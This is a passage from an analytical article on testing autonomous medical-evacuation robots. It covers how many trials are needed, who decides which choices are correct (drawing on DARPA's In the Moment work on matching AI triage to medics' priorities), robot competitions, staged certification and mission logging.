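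Official guidance is weakest on testing ethical behaviour. The manual requires testers to evaluate systems against the department's five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The guidebook, published nine months later, says these principles have "no clear and established standards" for testing and that requirements do not describe ethical behaviour in a testable form. An order that says where the vehicle goes with a casualty aboard would fill part of this gap, because testers can check a destination much more easily than whether a system is responsible.

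The guidance may not cover some of the most important machines. The manual excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that turns a commander's speech into rules. The guidebook excludes automatic systems without complex rules, so it probably doesn't cover a remote-controlled robot that responds to a lost link only with a stop timer. An army should test that timer too, and the test would be inexpensive.

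### How many trials are enough?

If a vehicle makes no wrong choice in 300 independent trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of completing all 300 trials without a wrong choice would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit, so supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a wrong choice. One wrong choice in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

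The trials have to be independent. If the software always gives the same answer to the same inputs, running one case 300 times amounts to a single trial.

The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test, mixed in roughly the same proportions. If just ten of the 300 trials included a lapsed order, ten correct choices would support only an error rate below about 26 per cent for lapsed orders, even though the overall figure is 1 per cent.

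Software changes cause a similar problem. If testers find a fault in trial 200, repair it and continue to trial 300, they have only 100 clean trials of the new version. Running 300 three-hour field trials takes 100 days at three a day, but the Department of Defense guidebook mentions systems that receive updates weekly or even daily. Most of the evidence for each version will therefore have to come from simulation, with fewer field trials to check that the simulation is still accurate.

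An average error rate of 1 per cent might be good enough. In the earlier example, wrongly finishing the delivery instead of taking the covered route lowers the casualty's chance of survival by about 24 percentage points. If that happened on one trip in 100, average survival would fall by about a quarter of a point. By comparison, drones hit the vehicle on 15 per cent of trips along the covered route. But software errors tend to cluster, and a vehicle that mishandles lapsed orders may do so every time. Testers will therefore learn more by searching for conditions that cause repeated errors than by adding more ordinary trials.

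### Who supplies the right answer?

Someone has to decide which of the robot's choices count as wrong. When the commander's order covers the case, testers can judge the choice against the order. Otherwise, they could ask experienced people, who may disagree.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built its *In the Moment* programme around such disagreements. The programme studies whether people are more willing to hand difficult decisions to an AI that decides the way they do. DARPA planned two years of work on triage in small units, followed by 18 months on mass-casualty events (DARPA, 2022). It then chose Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology to identify and measure the attributes on which decision-makers differ (DARPA, 2023).

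Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes one of the AI systems, in which a language model scores each possible decision on the attributes and a separate statistical step then makes the recommendation. A few examples of a person's decisions are enough to adjust the system to that person. Kitware, one of the developers, says the second phase has moved to cybersecurity.

The evaluation team reports its results in slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. It recruited 75 US military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, and analysed 64. Test scenarios measured four attributes:

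- how much a person's priorities depend on who was to blame for the situation
- how much they favour members of their own unit
- how much they protect their own safety
- whether they search for more patients or stay with the ones they have

Each participant then saw decisions by several AI systems, some matching their own profile and some not, and rated how much they trusted each one.

Participants trusted an AI more when it was a closer match, but the effect was small. The correlation was 0.22 for a single attribute and 0.23 for several together, so the match explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a matched AI and an unadjusted one, they chose the matched AI 85 per cent of the time. They could not choose to decide for themselves, so this figure does not show how often they would delegate a decision to an AI. Kitware's target for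 the second phase is also 85 per cent, but it refers to the share of decisions that people delegate, up from 60 per cent in the first.

McVay and colleagues describe how far the experts disagree by comparing their attribute scores, rather than by giving the share of cases in which two medics would treat different patients first. They found that a medic's scores predicted behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order of treatment and decisions about evacuation. This suggests that the differences reflect lasting priorities and not just carelessness on the day.

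A decision can match a person's priorities and still be wrong. *ALIGN* (2025) gives the example of an injured thief and a less seriously injured person who tried to stop the thief. The unadjusted AI treats the thief first, but it treats the other person first once its users set it to give weight to moral desert. Some medics might agree, but military medical ethics and the law of war allow only medical reasons to decide who comes first. The same problem arises with favouring one's own unit over an injured enemy prisoner. Testers should therefore remove unlawful answers before asking which of the rest an expert would choose.

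None of the four attributes compares a patient with a military task. The choice between searching and staying is the closest to the running case, since a robot with one casualty aboard may also have others waiting for it. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes triage questions whose answers are labelled with the priorities they express, because often no answer is clearly right. Testers could still label answers to evacuation cases in a similar way and check whether the vehicle acts on the priorities of the commander who signed its order.

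An army could show each case the order leaves open separately to a panel of 20 commanders and medics. Suppose 14 choose the covered route and six choose to finish the delivery. Two members picked at random would agree only 56 per cent of the time, and marking the minority answer as an error would be hard to defend. The testers could first add facts, such as how much ammunition the second position has, and ask again. If the panel still splits, its members probably disagree about values. The commander should then settle the question in the order, and the testers can check whether the vehicle obeys.

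*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes British trials of the same methods at two bases in October 2025. The researchers measured medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics also reviewed decisions supposedly made by a fellow medic and said whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl's announcement in March 2026 gave no results.

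Hiding the fact that a decision-maker is an AI is a good way to test whether shared priorities matter by themselves. But it can't show whether medics would delegate the same decisions to something they knew was a machine, and soldiers loading a comrade onto a robot will know it is one.

### Competitions and real missions

Ukraine's robot competitions already provide part of a field test. At Wild UGV, the contest near Lviv mentioned earlier, 20 teams spent two days on racing, an obstacle course and medical evacuation, according to UNITED24 Media. In the evacuation event, each team planned a route and brought a simulated casualty to a set location. Judges scored the robots' technical abilities and the operators' precision and skill.

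Operators steered the robots throughout, so the event tested how well people evacuate a casualty when the link works. The organisers could add a round in which a judge switches off the controller without warning. Teams would have to submit their robot's lost-link setting beforehand, and some would probably discover they had never chosen one. In a harder version, the robot would start with cargo and an order for a second delivery. A contest can't provide 300 trials of one vehicle, but it could quickly expose common faults across 20 teams.

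The next step could be limited use. The Department of Defense guidebook describes certifying a system one task at a time, much as people qualify in stages. A vehicle might first be approved to move into nearby cover with a casualty aboard, then to follow a recently scanned route to the surgeons. Approval to finish a delivery with a casualty aboard would come last, if at all.

In wartime the pressure to skip these steps will be strong. The guidebook describes a system that could save lives in an upcoming operation, but that testers have seen misbehave and have not tested in some of the expected conditions. It leaves open whether using the system would be ethical. An imperfect evacuation vehicle may be a reasonable choice for a casualty whom nobody else can reach, but a poor one if an armoured ambulance can come within the hour.

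Testing should continue after the vehicle enters service. The Department of Defense manual calls for monitoring in the field, a record of unexpected outcomes and a way to return to an earlier software version if problems appear. Ukrainian units already log their missions in the army's Delta system. If the link failed during a trip, a useful log would also include the last order and its time, the state of the casualty switch, the options the software evaluated and the reason for its choice. The surgeons could add the casualty's condition on arrival.

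The software could also run on robots that people are still steering. Without controlling the robot, it would record what it would do if the link failed at that moment, and reviewers could compare this with what the operator did. An army could collect many decisions this way without risking a casualty. The operator's choice isn't always the better one, and the comparison is fair only if the software uses just the information it would have without a link.

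Logs from real missions will still be incomplete, because a vehicle that burns on the road usually doesn't bring its log back to the surgeons. The surviving logs will therefore make the software's choices look safer than they were. Reviewers should count every trip on which contact failed, including those that left no log. For some trips, the only evidence will be the vehicle's last known position and the settings it left with.
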